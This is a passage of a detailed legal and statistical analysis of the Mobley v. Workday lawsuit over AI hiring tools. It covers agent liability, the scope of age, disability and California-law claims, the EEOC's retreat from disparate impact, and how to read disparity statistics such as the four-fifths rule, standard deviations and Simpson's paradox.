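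The software in the second and third rows is identical, and only the recruiter's habits differ. Under Chang's test, a supplier could therefore be an agent for one customer and not for the next, and it might have no way of knowing which. Lin's broader wording avoids that problem, but it could make a supplier an agent because of scores that everyone ignored. That may not matter much, because scores that recruiters ignored didn't cause the rejections, so the applicants would lose later on causation anyway.

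Candidate Skills Match and Spotlight belong in one of the table's two middle rows, depending on how the employer uses them. An employer that starts with the applicants graded A and rejects those graded D in bulk is using the features much like a shortlist. The table doesn't apply to an employer that turned them off.

Chang adds that a developer who publishes a model for anyone to download isn't the warehouse's agent if the warehouse runs the model on its own computers, because the developer never agreed to act for the warehouse. Only the warehouse would be liable, even if the model rejected applicants automatically.

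Chang also points to a lawsuit filed in January 2026 against Eightfold AI, another supplier of hiring software, in which the applicants relied on credit reporting laws instead of the agent theory. He attributes this to Eightfold's product, which recommends people to a recruiter and doesn't reject them itself. He may be right, but credit reporting claims also don't require applicants to prove a disparity between groups, and they might have chosen those claims for that reason alone.

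### Miller and the meaning of "agent"

Workday's main precedent is *Miller v. Maxwell's International*, a 1993 decision of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose rulings bind Lin. The court held that individual supervisors aren't personally liable under Title VII or the ADEA as their employer's agents. Workday reads the decision to mean that the word "agent" in these laws makes employers responsible for what their agents do, without making the agents themselves liable.

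Workday first made this argument at the May 2024 hearing. Its written briefs had accepted that an agent could be liable if an employer delegated traditional functions to it, and had disputed only whether employers had delegated such functions to Workday. Lin ruled that Workday had raised the argument too late, but she addressed it anyway.

In *Miller*, the Ninth Circuit gave two reasons for not holding individual employees personally liable. Congress had exempted small employers to protect those with limited resources, so it could hardly have meant to expose individual employees to liability. Personal liability was also unnecessary, because an employer that has to pay damages will soon correct its staff. Lin found that neither reason applies to Workday, because it is not an individual with limited resources and, as far as the complaint shows, its customers do not tightly control it.

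Workday also argued that if agents were liable, the statutes would have no need to mention employment agencies. Lin replied that agents and employment agencies have different duties. An employment agency must not refuse to refer people on prohibited grounds, while an employer's agent must follow the rules on hiring, firing and pay for whatever part of that work it takes on.

Lin's distinction between supervisors and companies is persuasive, but *Miller* weakens her textual argument. A supervisor is an agent in the ordinary sense, so the supervisors in *Miller* would have been liable if the court had read "any agent" literally. The Ninth Circuit instead relied on what Congress was trying to do, and it could do so again with suppliers, either to hold them liable or to exempt them.

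Chang calls Workday's argument a "regional outlier" because the Supreme Court and three other appeals courts have accepted some version of the agent theory. But the case is in that region, the Ninth Circuit, where the other three courts' decisions can be persuasive but aren't binding. The Supreme Court's support is a footnote in a 1978 case about pensions.

### Control over a model the employer can't inspect

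A more theoretical objection starts from the ordinary law of agency. In *Nationwide Mutual Insurance v. Darden* (1992), the Supreme Court held that when Congress uses a term without defining it, and the term has a settled meaning in the common law (the law judges have built up case by case), courts should assume Congress meant that meaning. Chang argues that "agent" is such a term and that its meaning comes from the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a standard summary of the common law from 2006. Lin's order cites neither *Darden* nor the Restatement, so Chang's argument offers a new basis for Lin's result rather than an account of how she reached it.

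The Restatement's definition has four parts:

- The principal, here the employer, shows that it agrees to the arrangement.
- The agent acts on the principal's behalf.
- The agent is subject to the principal's control.
- The agent also agrees, or simply does the work.

Chang thinks three of these are easy to show. An employer agrees by signing a contract with Workday and uploading its vacancies, and Workday screens applicants for the employer's purposes, not its own. Control is harder to show because the employer can't see the rules inside a proprietary model or supervise it as it runs. That makes Workday look more like an independent contractor, and Chang's imagined opponent would argue that the statute doesn't cover independent contractors.

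Chang answers that the Restatement requires a right of control, whether or not the employer uses it. A person can be an agent even if the principal has no right to control their professional judgment. Employers can still end the contract, turn features off, change the settings, audit the results and overrule individual decisions. Chang calls it "Functional Control Inversion" when the employer keeps those powers while the software does the moment-to-moment screening.

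This probably meets the Restatement's definition, which one appeals court has said requires only a "minimal level of control." But it proves less than Chang suggests. Someone who buys a spreadsheet can also cancel the subscription, change the settings and ignore the results, so these powers don't distinguish Workday from a spreadsheet maker. The difference has to come from the second part of the definition, and from whether the software screens applicants on the employer's behalf. This leads back to Lin's question about what the employer delegated.

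Control is a difficult issue for both sides. The plaintiffs need Workday to be independent enough that *Miller* doesn't apply, but controlled enough to be an agent. Workday says its customers keep full control, a position it repeated to ITPro in June 2026. That supports its claim that nobody delegated anything, but it also makes the control part of the Restatement's definition easier to satisfy.

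### Whether the theory depended on the EEOC

In June 2024 the Supreme Court held in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* that courts must find the best reading of an unclear statute themselves, instead of deferring to a government agency's reasonable reading as they had before. In January 2025 the EEOC took down its guidance on AI in hiring. If Lin's ruling rested on the EEOC's views, these changes would make it vulnerable. Workday has made a similar argument against the age claims, and Chang writes that conventional wisdom extends it to the agent theory.

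The objection does not undermine the ruling itself. Lin issued it two weeks after *Loper Bright*, and she based her discussion of agents on the statutes and court decisions, without citing any EEOC guidance. Chang adds that *Loper Bright* helps the plaintiffs because it directs courts to the statutory text, and so to the common-law meaning of "agent".

His claim that the EEOC's 2024 brief can still carry weight is less convincing. Courts may treat an agency's view as persuasive, but how persuasive depends partly on whether it is consistent with the agency's earlier and later statements. The brief quotes the guidance that the EEOC has since withdrawn, so the plaintiffs are safer not relying on the brief.

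### Whether employers really delegate the decision

Some critics doubt Mobley's factual allegations more than his legal arguments. *EEOC Argues Vendors Using Artificial Intelligence Tools Are Subject to Title VII* (2024), by Seyfarth, a law firm that represents employers, calls the theories "novel" and warns that the allegations "may not reflect the reality of how most employers are using AI in hiring". Lin couldn't consider that objection on a motion to dismiss, but it will matter much more once she looks at evidence.

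Workday says most customers have never used Candidate Skills Match, which gives the objection some support. In their current complaint, as Chang quotes it, the plaintiffs allege that employers "rely on the results of Workday's selection procedures", which is easier to prove than automatic rejection.

Workday has also warned about the consequences of a ruling against it, given that thousands of employers use its platform. The EEOC replied that no legal authority exempts a company for being too big. Chang argues that staffing firms and recruiters have faced agent liability for decades without collapsing, although two of the three cases he cites for this involve administrators of employee benefits. He expects suppliers and employers to divide the cost of liability by contract.

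### Employers' liability and the missing appeal

The agent theory adds a defendant without releasing the employer. In the 1978 footnote that Lin relied on, the Supreme Court said that an employer can't avoid its duties by handing a discriminatory programme to someone else. A company that rejected Mobley with the help of a biased tool could be liable along with Workday for that rejection, and he could have sued it too.

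An agent is subject to the same rules as an employer, but to hold Workday liable, the applicants must still prove that its tools caused an unlawful disparity. Workday can also still dispute that it was an agent, because Lin decided only that Mobley had plausibly alleged it.

No appeals court has reviewed the agent theory in this case. In July 2026 Lin refused to allow an early appeal, finding that it would not "materially advance the ultimate termination of the litigation," as Mealey's reported in *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026). That appeal concerned disparate impact claims under the ADEA, so it wouldn't have led to a review of the agent theory anyway. For now the theory has the authority of one trial judge's order, which other judges may follow if they find it convincing but don't have to.

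## Which discrimination laws cover the applicants' claims

If Workday is its customers' agent, the federal job discrimination laws apply to it, but each claim must still be one that its statute allows. The race claim clearly is, because Title VII expressly protects applicants as well as employees against practices with a disparate impact. The sex claim also relies on Title VII. Mobley asked to add it only in November 2025, nearly three years into the case, and Lin found good cause for the late change, as Maatman and colleagues report. The claims about age, California law and physical disability have been harder, and take up most of Lin's orders of 6 March and 22 June 2026.

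### Age: "any individual" or only employees

The ADEA clearly forbids an employer to reject a 52-year-old applicant deliberately because of her age. The dispute is over whether it also forbids neutral practices that happen to shut out older applicants. In *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005), the Supreme Court held that section 4(a)(2) of the ADEA allows disparate impact claims. That clause bars an employer from acting to "limit, segregate, or classify his employees" by age in a way that would deprive "any individual" of a job opportunity "or otherwise adversely affect his status as an employee".

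The clause refers to employees at its beginning and end but to "any individual" in the middle. Suppose a company won't consider anyone with more than ten years' experience for a payroll job. A 52-year-old who works in the company's sales department can challenge the rule on any reading of the clause, but a 52-year-old outsider can challenge it only if "any individual" includes people who don't work there. The members of Mobley's age collective are suing as applicants, so their claim depends on the broader reading.

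Two federal appeals courts have rejected that reading, both en banc, meaning the full court heard the case instead of the usual three judges. The Eleventh Circuit, which covers Alabama, Florida and Georgia, did so in *Villarreal v. R.J. Reynolds Tobacco* (2016). The Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, followed in *Kleber v. CareFusion* (2019).

Both courts relied on the words "or otherwise adversely affect his status as an employee", according to a brief that AARP (2026), the advocacy group for Americans aged 50 and over, filed in Mobley's case. They reasoned that these words make losing an opportunity one way of harming a person's status as an employee, so the clause protects only people who already have that status. The courts also compared the clause with a nearly identical one about labour unions, which protects a person's "status as an employee or applicant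 for employment". Congress evidently covered applicants expressly when it wanted to protect them. The Seventh Circuit found more examples of such express coverage in the ADEA's clauses on intentional discrimination and retaliation.

In 2017, between those two rulings, a judge in Lin's court reached the opposite conclusion in *Rabin v. PricewaterhouseCoopers*. He pointed out that Congress used only "employee" elsewhere in the ADEA but chose "any individual" here, which would be pointless if the clause protected only employees. He also relied on *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court decision that established disparate impact under Title VII. *Griggs* interpreted the same wording in Title VII, and he read the decision as protecting applicants too. He gave little weight to the union clause because unions and employers play different roles in hiring.

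AARP also cites a later Supreme Court case, *Robinson v. Shell Oil* (1997), in which the Court held that "employee" can include people who aren't current employees. The Court noted that in one provision of Title VII, "employees" most naturally means prospective employees.

The two sides' arguments are close in strength on the wording alone. *Griggs* helps the applicants less than it seems to, because in 1972 Congress added "or applicants for employment" to Title VII's version of the clause but not to the ADEA's. The addition may only have confirmed what the clause already meant under *Griggs*. But a judge who gives the most weight to the text could infer that the older wording, which is still in the ADEA, didn't cover applicants.

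### Workday's challenge to *Rabin*

Workday asked Lin in January 2026 to dismiss the age claims. Besides citing the two appeals courts, it argued that *Rabin* was out of date. The judge in *Rabin* had cited *Chevron*, the 1984 decision behind the old rule that courts should defer to agencies, and had noted that the EEOC read the ADEA as protecting applicants. *Loper Bright* overruled *Chevron* in 2024, so in Workday's view *Rabin* had lost its legal basis. Workday also pointed out that since 2017 members of Congress had introduced several bills to amend the ADEA and none had passed.

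AARP was not neutral, since its foundation had helped to represent the plaintiffs in both *Rabin* and *Kleber*. Its brief still has a good answer to the *Loper Bright* argument. The judge in *Rabin* first concluded that the statute's language, read with *Griggs* and *Smith*, made the applicants' right "plain". He then added that deference to the EEOC would lead to the same result, so his decision would stand without that deference.

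AARP also argued that *Loper Bright* left earlier decisions based on *Chevron* in force. This argument is weaker because it matters only where the earlier decision is binding, and one trial judge's ruling doesn't bind another.

Its third argument was that courts may still learn from an agency's view, especially one that dates from the statute's early days and hasn't changed. A few months after the ADEA became law, the Department of Labor, which then enforced it, declared that tests given before hiring must be reasonably necessary for the work and apply equally to all applicants. The EEOC, which later took over enforcement, has kept that position.

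The failed bills prove little either way. Most bills fail for reasons unrelated to their merits, and the Supreme Court has warned against treating Congress's inaction as approval of a court's reading. Representative Sylvia Garcia, who introduced a bill in 2025 to undo *Villarreal* and *Kleber*, said the ADEA had always protected job seekers and that the two rulings had created a "legal loophole". Her bill's failure is therefore poor evidence that Congress agreed with the rulings.

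On 6 March 2026 Lin let the age claims continue. According to HR Dive (2026), she held that *Rabin* hadn't depended on deference and that the Supreme Court had rejected arguments like the one about failed bills. She also found the EEOC's longstanding view persuasive under *Skidmore v. Swift* (1944), which *Loper Bright* had left in place. *Skidmore* allows a court to give an agency's interpretation as much weight as its reasoning deserves.

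Bussing, an employment lawyer, called Workday's arguments "sketchy" and guessed that the company wanted to delay the case or narrow it enough to settle. Her criticism is fair for the arguments based on *Loper Bright* and the failed bills, but too harsh for the one about the statute's wording, which two full appeals courts have accepted and the Ninth Circuit has yet to decide.

### The refused appeal and what a reversal would remove

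A party in a federal case must normally wait for the final judgment before it appeals. On 27 March 2026 Workday asked Lin to let it appeal the age question to the Ninth Circuit immediately. The plaintiffs filed a new complaint the same day, which made it unclear whether an appeal about the old one still had a purpose. Workday argued that it did, and suggested that if Lin disagreed, she could let it file a new motion for judgment to give the Ninth Circuit something to review, according to Mealey's *Workday* (2026).

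Lin refused in July. As Mealey's reported, she noted that she had already provisionally certified the age collective, that the parties were still gathering evidence and that the plaintiffs had amended their complaint. An appeal at that point wouldn't have ended the case any sooner, since the race, sex and disability claims would have continued even if Workday had won. But her refusal means both sides may spend years on an age claim that the Ninth Circuit could later rule the law never allowed.

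If the Ninth Circuit sided with Workday, the whole ADEA part of the case would end, because Lin has already dismissed the claim of intentional age discrimination. The collective of more than 15,000 people would end too, because it exists only under the ADEA. Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent* explains that none of the other federal statutes in the case allows a judge to certify a group conditionally so that people can be told about the suit and join it.

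Title VII and the ADA would still cover the claims about race, sex and disability. Older applicants would still have their claim under California law, since a ruling on the ADEA's wording wouldn't settle the meaning of a state statute. They would have to pursue it as a class action under Rule 23, which Lin hasn't yet permitted. The plaintiffs seem to have planned for this. Their September 2026 motion proposes a subclass based on age, and Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* lists the statutes for the motion as Title VII, the ADA and California's FEHA, of which only FEHA covers age.

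The collective also lets some applicants bring a kind of age claim that they couldn't bring in their local federal courts. *Villarreal* or *Kleber* would bar the claim of a rejected 55-year-old in Atlanta or Chicago, but she could opt in to a nationwide collective in San Francisco, where neither decision is binding.

### California law and the applicant in Texas

The plaintiffs' first attempt to use FEHA failed in March 2026. Some of them live outside California, and they had given no facts connecting their rejections to the state. Lin dismissed the claims but gave the plaintiffs until 27 March to file a corrected version. Bussing predicted that they would add the missing facts and that Workday's win wouldn't matter.

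The new complaint connected the case to California in two ways. At least one member of the affected class had applied unsuccessfully for jobs located there. The second connection mattered more for the rest of the class: Workday allegedly designed, developed, maintained and controlled its tools from its California headquarters, and the scoring and rejection of applications "originate[d] in" the state. Workday didn't challenge the allegations about where it built and ran the tools, according to HR Dive.

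Workday's lawyers argued that it "makes no sense" to apply California law to a Texas employer and a Texas applicant when the job is also in Texas, ITPro reported. The example is effective because neither the applicant nor the employer has any obvious reason to think about California.

Before ruling, Lin issued a tentative view in late May that California law applied and told both sides to address it, according to Law360. At the hearing on 15 June, she called Workday's position "odd". She suggested that if the applicant's location determined the law, the company would have to answer to "the laws of all 50 states and countries around the world" (Eslinger, 2026, *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*). A national supplier might be better off under its home state's law alone.

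Lin's order of 22 June accepted the new complaint. Workday had argued that states can't apply their laws to conduct beyond their borders. Lin replied that the relevant conduct was Workday's own and allegedly took place in California. California isn't regulating another state when it regulates what a company does inside California, wherever the affected worker lives. Under the order, FEHA can therefore cover people who applied for jobs elsewhere in the United States and in other countries, as Insurance Journal noted.

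Workday also argued that any liability it had as an alleged agent must depend on the liability of the employer it was working for. If FEHA doesn't cover a Texas employer that hires a Texan, Workday said, it shouldn't cover that employer's software supplier either.

Lin rejected this based on *Raines v. U.S. Healthworks Medical Group*, a 2023 California Supreme Court decision about a company that medically screened job applicants for employers. The court held that such a company is directly liable for its "own engagement in FEHA-regulated activities on the employer's behalf." Whether the employer is also liable makes no difference. The US District Court for the Northern District of California (2024) had already cited *Raines* in the federal part of the case, in questions to the parties before a May 2024 hearing. It asked whether rejecting a candidate, rather than offering an interview, is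 a function that employers traditionally exercise.

In Workday's example, the Texan may be able to sue Workday under California law for its part in the rejection, but nothing in the order lets him sue the Texas employer under that law. This result is untidy, but it follows from *Raines* because each company is liable for its own conduct.

The plaintiffs still have to prove where the conduct took place. That may be harder for Spotlight and Fetch than for Candidate Skills Match, because Workday didn't own HiredScore until April 2024. For scores from before that date, evidence about Workday's headquarters may do little to show where HiredScore's staff built and ran the software.

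Maatman and colleagues, who represent employers, warn that the order could affect any company that develops or operates AI hiring tools in California. A supplier that develops and operates its tools entirely in another state could use the same reasoning in its defense. The ruling may therefore matter much more to California's software industry than to its competitors elsewhere.

### Jill Hughes and the gaps in a résumé

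The case includes two disability claims. Mobley's claim involves anxiety and depression, and relies partly on the assessments and personality tests that some employers required. Lin let it proceed in July 2024. Jill Hughes, who has asthma and a history of cancer, claims that the software discriminated against her because of physical disabilities, which a résumé doesn't normally mention.

Lin dismissed the first version of Hughes's claim in March 2026 because it made "no factual allegations" about how Workday's products disadvantaged people with physical disabilities. She let Hughes file a new version because it wasn't clear that doing so would be futile. Bussing agreed with the dismissal because she doubted that a screening tool could tell that an applicant had cancer or asthma. But she expected many claims that AI had inferred something an applicant never disclosed, and thought they would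 succeed on different facts.

Hughes's second version added the allegation that hiring algorithms can pick up interruptions in employment, medical leave and "patterns consistent with treatment and recovery", all of which are more common among people with conditions such as cancer and asthma. Software that marks down applicants with gaps could therefore disadvantage these people without identifying their illness.

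Workday responded that Lin had allowed Hughes to repair her old claim, not to introduce a new theory about proxies for physical disability. In the June order, Lin held that her permission clearly covered the new allegations. According to HR Dive, Lin also thought they strengthened the claim by linking Hughes's rejections to screening based on medical leave and treatment patterns.

The claim therefore goes ahead, but Lin did not find that Workday's software recognises signs of illness or that a gap lowers anyone's score. The passages that Maatman and colleagues quote mostly describe what "algorithmic hiring tools can" do, which does not show what Workday's tools did to Hughes.

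The claim is more plausible for HiredScore than for Candidate Skills Match. HiredScore shows recruiters an applicant's employment gaps, so a gap could count against her even if it has no effect on her grade. Whether the plaintiffs could blame Workday would depend on how much of the harm came from the software's display rather than the recruiter's own judgment. Candidate Skills Match ignores the timing of an applicant's experience, so a gap should not directly affect the score.

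Employment gaps are also common among people who have lost a job or raised children. A gap is therefore a poor sign of illness in any single case, but that doesn't defeat a disparate impact claim. Hughes has to show only that the software screened out people with disabilities and that the practice wasn't justified, not that it singled out cancer survivors.

### What Lin has thrown out

The plaintiffs' largest loss was the claim of intentional discrimination, which failed in July 2024 because Mobley hadn't plausibly alleged intent, as the law firm Proskauer explains. Mobley's original complaint also included a claim under section 1981, according to Chang. This nineteenth-century civil rights law bans race discrimination in contracts, including employment contracts, but it applies only to intentional discrimination, so the same ruling ended that claim.

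In June 2026 Lin dismissed FaithLinh Rowe's claim that the tools had a disparate impact on her as an Asian American. The previous complaint's allegations about race concerned only Black applicants, and the plaintiffs hadn't asked for permission to add another group. Lin did not decide whether Workday's tools disadvantage Asian American applicants. Rowe remains one of the named plaintiffs.

The same order removed a new argument that Workday is liable as a direct employer because it uses the disputed tools to hire its own staff. This differs from the agent theory, which concerns the work Workday does for its customers. Lin struck the direct-employer argument because, again, the plaintiffs hadn't obtained permission to add it, and she didn't decide whether it was right.

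In early 2026, Workday asked Lin to strike the complaint's allegations about the recruitment, promotion and retention of employees, but she refused, according to MLex's *Workday partly loses bid to dismiss US discrimination claims* (2026).

### The federal government's retreat

All the remaining claims depend on disparate impact, which the federal government has opposed as a basis for liability since 2025. On 27 January 2025 the EEOC removed guidance from its website that it had issued in 2023. The guidance explained that the usual Title VII rules on disparate impact apply when an employer uses an algorithm to select people.

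On 23 April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which declares a policy of eliminating disparate impact liability "in all contexts". It directs federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing such liability, expressly including under Title VII. In December 2025, the Department of Justice repealed its own disparate impact rules under Title VI, a separate part of the Civil Rights Act that covers programmes receiving federal money.

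None of this ends Mobley's suit. An executive order can direct the agencies the president controls, but it can't repeal an act of Congress, and Title VII itself contains the rules on disparate impact. Applicants can enforce those rules in court without the government's help. A lawyer on the Duane Morris podcast said the order outlawed the theory "at least insofar as EEOC actions" but that private plaintiffs were still using it. "Outlawed" is a little strong, since the order changes what the EEOC chooses to enforce without changing the law.

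The withdrawn guidance had even less legal force. It was the EEOC's explanation of existing law, so its withdrawal didn't change applicants' rights, though employers lost a useful guide. FEHA is a California statute, and neither the order nor the withdrawal changes its text.

The retreat still matters in practice because the EEOC can investigate employers and bring its own lawsuits, and it supported Mobley at a crucial point in 2024. Applicants now have to find lawyers who can afford a long and technical case. In their request for a class action, the plaintiffs argue that the cost and complexity would make individual suits unrealistic, according to *Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class* (Hoff, 2026).

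The age claim is also more vulnerable than the race claim to a change in EEOC policy. Unlike Title VII, the ADEA has no detailed section on disparate impact, so the claim depends on how courts read section 4(a)(2). Lin gave some weight to the EEOC's longstanding view that this section protects applicants. The guidance that the EEOC withdrew was about Title VII and the ADA, so withdrawing it didn't change that view. If the EEOC did abandon the view, Workday would have a better argument on appeal, although Lin relied mainly on *Rabin*'s reading of the statute.

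### Where each claim stands

The table shows the status of the claims in early December 2026. Every claim that is going ahead alleges disparate impact, and Workday can still contest all of them on the evidence.

| Claim | Statute | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Race (Black applicants) | Title VII | Going ahead since July 2024 |
| Sex | Title VII | Going ahead; the plaintiffs asked to add it in November 2025 |
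| Age | ADEA | Going ahead as a collective action; Lin refused an early appeal in July 2026 |
| Disability: Mobley's anxiety and depression | ADA | Going ahead since July 2024 |
| Disability: Hughes's asthma and history of cancer | ADA | Going ahead since June 2026, after Lin dismissed the first version in March |
| Race, sex and age, including applicants outside California | FEHA | Going ahead since June 2026, after Lin dismissed the first version in March |
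| Race (Rowe, as an Asian American) | Title VII | Lin dismissed it in June 2026 on procedural grounds |
| Intentional discrimination | Federal statutes, including section 1981 | Lin dismissed it in July 2024 |
| Aiding and abetting customers' discrimination | FEHA | Lin dismissed it in July 2024 |
| Workday as a direct employer, through its own hiring | A theory of liability, not a separate claim | Lin struck it out in June 2026 on procedural grounds |

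## Showing that the tools put some groups at a disadvantage

Even if a statute covers their claims, the applicants must show that Workday's tools produced worse results for their group than for others. Mobley's first evidence was that he had applied for more than 100 jobs and been hired for none.

### What a hundred rejections prove

The lower each application's chance of success, the less surprising that record is. If every application had a 5% chance, and no result affected another, 100 straight failures would happen about 0.6% of the time (0.95 to the power of 100). With a 2% chance, they would happen about 13% of the time, and with a 1% chance, about 37%.

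The average chance of an offer across every job on Workday's platform is a poor guide to one person's chances. Workday's worldwide totals for 2024 had about 13 applications for every offer, so the average chance was nearly 8%. At that rate, only about one applicant in 3,600 would fail 100 times in a row, which seems to help Mobley. But the average would be almost the same, 7.9%, if half of all applications went to jobs that accept 15% of applicants and half to jobs that accept 0.8%. Someone who applied only for the harder jobs would then have about a 45% chance of failing 100 times in a row.

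The average success rate is also falling. Applications grew by 26% in 2024 while offers grew by only 9%, which implies a success rate of about 9% the year before. Applicants in general were getting more rejections, whatever their age or race.

The results probably weren't independent either. Someone who sends much the same résumé to 100 employers has the same strengths and weaknesses each time, so a long run of failures is more likely than the simple calculation suggests. People who sue are also not a random sample. If a million people sent 100 applications apiece, each with a 5% chance of success, about 5,900 of them would be turned down every time, even without discrimination. In 2025 four more people over 40 gave accounts like Mobley's, with hundreds of applications each and hardly any interviews, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Their accounts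 are weaker evidence than four randomly chosen ones would be, because they came forward after being turned down so often.

The biggest weakness of using Mobley's rejections as evidence is that there is nobody to compare him with. Even if bad luck can't explain them, a white 30-year-old with a similar résumé might have been rejected just as often.

None of this defeated the claim on the motion to dismiss, because at that stage discrimination only had to be a plausible explanation. HRMorning's *AI Hiring Discrimination* recounts that the speed and hour of one rejection also supported the allegation that the "decision was automated". At trial, the plaintiffs will have to prove that the disparity more likely than not exists and that the tools caused it, which requires figures for whole groups. Mobley described his position fairly well when he said "I'm smelling the smoke, not necessarily seeing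 the fire" in an interview quoted by Financial Express.

### Selection rates, the four-fifths rule and standard deviations

A selection rate is the share of a group's applicants who pass a given stage, such as getting an interview or a good grade. Suppose 10,000 people from group X and 40,000 from group Y apply for the same kind of job. Employers select 900 from X and 4,000 from Y, so the selection rates are 9% and 10%.

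One way to judge the gap is to divide the lower rate by the higher one, which gives 0.90 here. Under the four-fifths rule, which US agencies adopted in their 1978 guidelines, a ratio below 0.80 generally counts as evidence of disparate impact. X's rate would have to fall below 8% for the ratio to be that low. The guidelines cover race, sex and ethnic group, but not age or disability, so for those last two the rule is at most a useful comparison.

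The other way is to ask how easily chance could have produced the gap. Employers selected 4,900 of the 50,000 applicants, or 9.8%. If group membership made no difference, X would get about 980 of those places on average. The actual number would typically vary by about 27 either way, which is the standard deviation. X got 900 places, 80 fewer than expected, so the shortfall is about 3 standard deviations.

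Since 1977 the Supreme Court has treated gaps of more than two or three standard deviations as a sign that something other than chance caused them. A March 2026 opinion in a pay case against Bloomberg uses the usual conversion, in which chance alone would produce a gap of at least two standard deviations about 5% of the time, according to Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court Recommends Denial Of Class Certification*. In that case, women in the proposed national class earned 3.1% less than comparable men, but the gap was only 1.64 standard deviations, and the plaintiff's expert accepted that it wasn't statistically significant.

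The two measures can give very different results. With 100 times as many applicants and the same rates, X would be 8,000 places short of an expected 98,000, but the standard deviation would grow only tenfold, to about 266. The ratio would still be 0.90, while the gap would be about 30 standard deviations. The opposite can happen when there are few applicants. If an employer interviews 3 of 20 applicants from X and 5 of 20 from Y, the ratio is 0.60, well below four-fifths, but X is only one interview short of its expected four. That gap is about 0.8 standard deviations, which is too small to support any conclusion.

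### What the plaintiffs' expert found

The plaintiffs filed their main statistics with the September 2026 motion for class certification. According to Duane Morris, Black applicants' rejection rates differed from expected outcomes by more than 18 standard deviations and women's by more than 15, and the disparities for Black women were even larger. The experts analyzed the tools' grades as well as the rejections.

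Chance can't explain figures like these, but on a platform with hundreds of millions of applications, they could reflect either a large disparity or quite a small one. In each of the three invented cases in the table, 20% of applicants are Black, employers select 8% of all applicants, and the gap is about 18 standard deviations.

| Applications analysed | Black applicants' selection rate | Other applicants' selection rate | Ratio |
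| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50,000 | 3.6% | 9.1% | 0.40 |
| 1 million | 7.0% | 8.2% | 0.85 |
| 10 million | 7.7% | 8.1% | 0.95 |

The first case would be a scandal. The third easily passes the four-fifths rule, but nearly 8,000 fewer Black applicants would be selected than if their selection rate matched that of the other applicants. Duane Morris gives the standard deviations without the selection rates, so the public discussion of "18 standard deviations" has mostly been about how certain the disparity is, and very little about how large it is.

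A small disparity may be enough in law. In *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014), the federal appeals court in Boston considered a drug test that more than 98% of Black police officers and more than 99% of white officers passed. The ratio of the pass rates was close to 1, but the court held that a statistically significant gap was enough for the officers' opening case, even if it was small. That decision doesn't bind Lin, and she could still decide that a very small gap is too weak to support a claim about hundreds of employers.

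The result for Black women may be more informative about the size of the gap in rates. They are a smaller group than all Black applicants, and the same gap normally produces fewer standard deviations in a smaller group. If the larger disparity for Black women means more standard deviations, measured against a similar comparison group, then their gap in rates must also be wider.

The expert produced no equivalent result for age. According to Workday's November 2026 filings, as summarised by Bot Mutiny, the data the plaintiffs obtained didn't include applicants' ages, so the expert didn't analyse age. This is a serious gap because the age claim is the one more than 15,000 people have joined.

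### Rejections at night and at weekends

The September motion also argues that many applicants receive rejections very soon after applying, often in the evening, overnight or at a weekend, and that this timing suggests automated decisions instead of individual review.

The share of rejection emails sent outside office hours is weaker evidence of automated decisions than it seems. A nine-to-five working week covers 40 of the week's 168 hours, so 76% of rejections sent at random times would arrive outside office hours, even if a person had made every decision the previous afternoon. Time zones add to the problem, since 1:50 a.m. in New York is 10:50 p.m. in California and mid-morning or later in much of Asia.

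The delay between application and rejection is better evidence. If a rejection arrives within an hour of a midnight application, as Mobley says happened with Unum, a person is unlikely to have read the application carefully. Thousands of such cases would be strong evidence that software rejected people without review. But the plaintiffs would still need to see the employers' settings to rule out knockout questions and bulk closures as the cause.

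The timing of rejections also has to be linked to group membership. If 30% of Black applicants and 30% of white applicants are rejected within an hour, the process is automated but shows no disparity at that stage. Timing would be much more useful evidence if the rates were 30% for Black applicants and 20% for white applicants among people who gave the same answers to the knockout questions, because the disparity would then have arisen before any recruiter could have read the résumé.

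### When adding employers together misleads

Workday's lawyers object that the plaintiffs have lumped together different products and hiring situations, and the objection has a sound statistical basis. Duane Morris lists the factors that Workday says determine an applicant's result, including qualifications, job requirements, employer, industry and location.

Two hypothetical employers treat groups X and Y alike. A supermarket accepts 10% of applicants from each group, and a museum accepts 2% from each. X sends 200 applications to the supermarket and 800 to the museum, while Y does the reverse.

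| | X: accepted / applied | Y: accepted / applied |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supermarket (10%) | 20 / 200 | 80 / 800 |
| Museum (2%) | 16 / 800 | 4 / 200 |
| Both together | 36 / 1,000 (3.6%) | 84 / 1,000 (8.4%) |

The pooled ratio is 0.43, and the gap is about 4.5 standard deviations. The whole difference comes from where people applied, but someone who saw only the bottom row would conclude that X faces severe discrimination. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox.

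Pooling can also hide discrimination. Suppose the supermarket accepts 8% of X and 10% of Y, and the museum 1.5% of X and 2% of Y, but now X sends 800 of its 1,000 applications to the supermarket and Y sends only 200 of its 1,000, with the rest going to the museum. X gets 67 acceptances and Y gets 36, so X seems strongly favoured although both employers accept it at a lower rate than Y. For the same reason, a bias audit that adds up many employers' applicants can wrongly suggest discrimination or hide it, so a reassuring ratio from a pooled audit of a hiring tool is weak evidence without the figures for each kind of job.

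Calculating the expected number of acceptances separately for each job, then adding up the shortfalls, avoids this problem. In the first example, X's expected acceptances are 20 at the supermarket and 16 at the museum, the same as its actual acceptances, so the disparity disappears. In the second example, the method would reveal X's disadvantage.

The strength of Workday's objection therefore depends on how the expert calculated the "expected outcomes" behind the 18 standard deviations. Differences between industries and locations could have created most of the gap if the expert compared everyone on the platform at once, but not if the expert compared Black and white applicants for the same job and then combined the results. Even if the expert controlled for the job, a disparity averaged over many employers could come from a few of them.

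### Who counts as qualified

Applicants for the same job can differ in ways that legitimately matter. Suppose 1,000 people from group X and 1,000 from group Y apply to a hospital as nurses, but only 300 of X's applicants hold a licence, compared with 600 of Y's. The hospital hires one in ten of the licensed applicants from each group, so it takes 30 people from X and 60 from Y. The ratio of X's hiring rate to Y's is 0.50 among all applicants but 1 among licensed applicants, and the second figure is the fairer test.

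The Supreme Court took this approach in *Hazelwood School District v. United States* (1977), a case about the hiring of Black teachers. The Court compared the racial makeup of the district's teaching staff with that of qualified teachers in the area, not with that of the district's pupils or the general population.

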